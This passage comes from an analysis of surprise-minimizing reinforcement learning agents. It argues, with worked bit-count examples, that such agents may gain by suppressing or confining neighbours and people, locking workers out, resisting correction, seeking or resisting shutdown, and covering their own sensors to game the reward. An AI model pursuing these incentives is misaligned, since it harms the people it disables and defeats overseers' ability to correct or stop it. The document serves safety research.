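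Other agents may also resist. Suppose an attempt to stop one adds 20 bits of surprise, and a failed attempt starts a conflict that adds 2 bits per step for 1,000 steps. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the attempt adds an expected 220 bits, compared with 105 for hiding. The attempt is better than hiding only if the chance of failure is below about 4 percent. A much stronger agent would meet that condition more often.

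### When better prediction removes the incentive

A capable agent might also learn what its neighbours are going to do. Whether this helps depends on what the agent minimizes. Suppose a neighbour is always in one of two rooms, in full view of the agent. It may stay in one room, swap rooms at every step, or toss a coin at every step to decide where to go. Once the agent knows the neighbour's habits, it pays these costs per step, in bits:

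| What the agent minimizes | Neighbour stays put | Neighbour swaps rooms | Neighbour tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise under a tally of past states (as in SMiRL) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent visitation entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy rate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Belief entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use almost the same example to distinguish their method from SMiRL.

Predicting well does not help an agent that minimizes latent visitation entropy or surprise under a tally of the states it has visited. A perfectly predictable neighbour can raise the agent's penalty as much as a random one, and the agent can lower that penalty only by changing what the neighbour does or, in SMiRL's case, by looking elsewhere. Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately penalize predictable change. They speculate that an agent skilled at keeping its environment from changing will generally learn more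 complex behaviour. If they are right, this penalty makes their agents more capable and also gives them more reason to interfere.

An agent that minimizes its entropy rate has less reason to interfere as its predictions improve. It still gains by stopping whatever remains unpredictable. For example, the agents trained by Jarne Ornia and colleagues switched off the moving obstacles in their grid world.

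An agent that minimizes belief entropy can leave even a neighbour that behaves randomly alone, as long as it can keep watching. If there are two such neighbours in different places, it cannot watch both, so it has a reason to stop at least one of them. An agent rewarded for information gain does not have this incentive, but, as Rhinehart and colleagues note, it may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands.

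### When cooperation is worth more

A surprise minimizer benefits from cooperating with another agent that prevents more surprise than it causes. Suppose a neighbour causes the minimizer 1 bit of surprise per step but repairs a roof whose leaks would cause 3 bits per step. Over 1,000 steps, keeping the neighbour results in 1,000 bits of surprise. Removing the neighbour results in 3,020 bits, with 20 from the removal and 3,000 from the leaks. The minimizer therefore does better to leave the neighbour free to repair the roof.

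This protects the neighbour only while the agent needs the neighbour's repairs. If the agent learns to mend the roof itself, it would gain by suppressing the neighbour. Even before then, the agent would gain by preventing the neighbour from doing anything except repairs, so this kind of cooperation is compatible with close confinement.

Two surprise minimizers might threaten each other less than Rhinehart and colleagues expect, because each has a reason to settle into a narrow routine that the other can predict more easily. But by Ashby's law, a minimizer that holds something steady often has to vary its responses, and another minimizer could find those hard to predict.

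### Evidence from small simulations

Several simulated agents have done part of what the argument predicts. IC2 agents stopped particles and shot monsters, the Control policy in Adversarial Surprise locked a door against a disturbance that had not yet begun, and surprise minimizers in other experiments caught butterflies. Berseth and colleagues also report results from two Atari games. In Carnival, the SMiRL agent reduced the number of moving objects. In Assault, it hid on the left of the screen and was also good at shooting ships, so one agent may combine hiding with suppression.

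Each of these environments gave the agent an easy way to stop the disturbance, such as a gun, a door or a tagging action. None of the experiments put two learning robots in the same world or let an agent choose between disabling another agent and cooperating with it. The experiments show that rewards for low entropy can teach agents to remove simple disturbances. Applying this result to people rather than particles is an extrapolation from the formula, although the formula gives no reason to expect the incentive to disappear.

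The experiments also give reasons to doubt that a strong surprise minimizer would usually suppress disturbances. SMiRL agents often hid when they could choose where to look, and an agent with a poor model of the world may not represent the disturbances it would have a reason to stop.

### Shutdown and correction

People who want to switch an agent off or change how it behaves are a special kind of disturbance. Berseth and colleagues do not discuss shutdown by people, so the cases below are deductions from SMiRL's reward, not findings. Each case depends on what counts toward the agent's reward after someone switches it off.

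If an agent stops accumulating reward when it shuts down, shutdown can be attractive, because SMiRL's reward is never above zero when states are discrete. Staying on therefore can't add more to the agent's total reward than shutting down, which adds zero.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the end of all observations and actions, and show that the agent values it like an endless state with a reward of zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain, immediate death whenever it can. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, it avoids death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal, even if it has no concept of death.

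SMiRL agents tried to end their episodes until Berseth and colleagues prevented it. In Doom, agents learned to finish the episode as soon as possible, which they attribute to the agent returning to a similar starting state. In Tetris, an agent could keep the board's entropy low by piling every piece into one tower and losing quickly.

The sign of the reward does not explain the Doom result on its own, because the reward there can be positive. For pictures and robot joints, the density model is a bell curve, and each measurement $s$ contributes

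$$-\left(\ln\sigma+\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average so far and $\sigma$ the typical deviation from it. Suppose a joint angle has a typical deviation of 0.1 radians. Its average contribution is 1.8 per step, so the agent has a reason to keep going. If the designer measures the same angle in degrees, the contribution falls to −2.2, and the agent has a reason to stop. In an episode of fixed length the unit makes no difference to which behaviour is best, but if the agent can end the episode, a designer's choice of unit could decide whether it avoids its off switch or seeks it.

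The score might instead continue while the agent is off, and count "off" as an unchanging state. Suppose the agent's tally holds 100 counts, one of them for being off. The first step of being off adds 6.6 bits of surprise, the hundredth adds 1 bit, and the thousandth adds 0.14. A short-sighted agent would avoid shutdown because of the initial surprise, but one that plans far enough ahead would find permanent shutdown close to ideal.

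An agent's incentive to resist being switched off also changes if it will be restarted. Suppose an agent in a quiet room incurs 0.1 bits of surprise per step. Switching it off for 100 steps avoids at most 10 bits. If it then wakes in a rearranged room and incurs 30 bits while getting used to it, it is at least 20 bits worse off and has a reason to resist. In a noisy room, where it incurs 1 bit per step, the same pause could avoid nearly 100 bits, which would give the agent a reason to switch itself off.

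An attraction to shutdown would not make the agent safe. If it prefers to stay off permanently, it has a reason to disable anyone who might turn it on again before switching itself off. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use suicidal agents as a safeguard, since one would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

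A surprise minimizer accepts permanent shutdown more readily than correction. A person who retrains the agent leaves it running but changes its habits, which takes it into states that are improbable given its record. The person's visits are also hard to predict. A far-sighted agent may still accept corrections that eventually make its surroundings calmer, much as the agent in the shelter example accepts the surprise of building, but it has a reason to keep the person out if the corrections bring lasting variety.

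These incentives matter only if the agent can discover them. An agent that has never experienced a shutdown or a correction in training would have to infer the consequences from its model of the world. Experience can also mislead an agent. Martin and colleagues prove that an idealized learning agent becomes certain it will survive the path it is on, whatever the true risk, because it never observes its own death.

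### Could a penalty for unusual behaviour make agents safer?

Berseth and colleagues suggest the opposite use of the same drive, which is to discourage behaviour that nobody intended. A designer who rewards the wrong thing may get such behaviour because it scores well. Much of it would be unusual, so adding a penalty for surprise might make it less likely.

Suppose a warehouse robot can earn 2 points more than for ordinary work by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. The designer deducts 1 point per bit of surprise, and the robot's tally holds 100 counts, one of them for this trick. The first time the robot uses the trick, it loses 6.6 points for surprise, which outweighs the 2 extra points it earns.

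With each use, however, the trick becomes more familiar. By the 33rd use in a row, its surprise has fallen to 2 bits, and from then on each use is a net gain. Starting the model with good examples can delay this. Berseth and colleagues started one of their models with eight recordings of walking, 2,048 time steps in all. With a tally of that size, the trick would not reach that point until about the 682nd use. If the model never updated, the robot would lose 11 points every time it used the trick.

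A fixed model of normal behaviour is therefore safer against repeated exploits, but it penalizes good behaviour that is missing from its examples. A robot that leaves its route to help an injured worker would receive the same kind of penalty as one that cheats. The penalty also does not cover harm that the state description omits. If the robot records only parcels and shelves, an injury adds no surprise.

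The safeguard is least useful against suppression. Locking the workers out of the warehouse is surprising once, but afterwards the warehouse is quieter and the robot encounters less surprise at every step. A robot with a long horizon could therefore gain from locking the door even if its task reward gave it no reason to.

The existing experiments do not settle how well the safeguard would work. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL's reward to help when the task requires avoiding unpredictable situations, such as falls in the walking task. They did not test it alongside a task reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour.

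### Safety work on homeostatic agents

Researchers have discussed safety in more detail for a related design, the homeostatic agent, which keeps chosen quantities near target values. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes a reward of the form

$$-\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2,$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets the importance of each quantity. Because both too little and too much lower the reward, an agent that has reached its targets has little reason to go to extremes and can rest. Pihlakas argues that it would also have no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new targets, and so would be easier to interrupt or correct than an agent that maximizes something without limit.

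A homeostatic agent with a target for room temperature gains nothing by stopping a person from moving around, while a SMiRL agent whose state description includes the person loses reward with every unfamiliar movement. But if the person keeps opening a window, the homeostatic agent also gains by locking it. Pihlakas lists as an open problem how several homeostatic agents would avoid interfering with one another's targets, and suggests that they would need a system of authorization and accountability. The designer can add targets for avoiding harm or side effects, but the agent's restraint then comes from those targets and not from homeostasis alone.

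Pihlakas's argument is conceptual. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents eight main benchmarks for testing homeostasis, bounded objectives, resource sharing among agents and related themes.

An experiment on a different weakness gives reason for caution about bounded rewards. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in small grid worlds to complete a task such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Each agent also had three needs that grew over time, and it earned extra reward whenever it lowered them. It could earn at most 0.75 per episode this way, which was the level of need at the start. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero without any work.

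In the door-and-key task, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the reset action and only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without it and none of 20 with it. On every layout Metoyer checked, some way of completing the task earned more than the 0.75 limit, but the agents with the reset action kept acting almost at random. The best policies used the reset once or twice and still completed the task, but the learning algorithm did not find them. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the door-and-key task.

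Metoyer's reward measured unmet needs, not surprise, so the result does not show what a surprise minimizer would do. A surprise minimizer could have an even simpler shortcut, which is to cover its own camera. Its observations would then stop changing, and a reward based on them would soon reach its maximum. The covered camera would be the perfect hiding place from the earlier example, in which stopping other disturbances never becomes worthwhile. The agent would have a reason to stop only the people who might uncover the camera.
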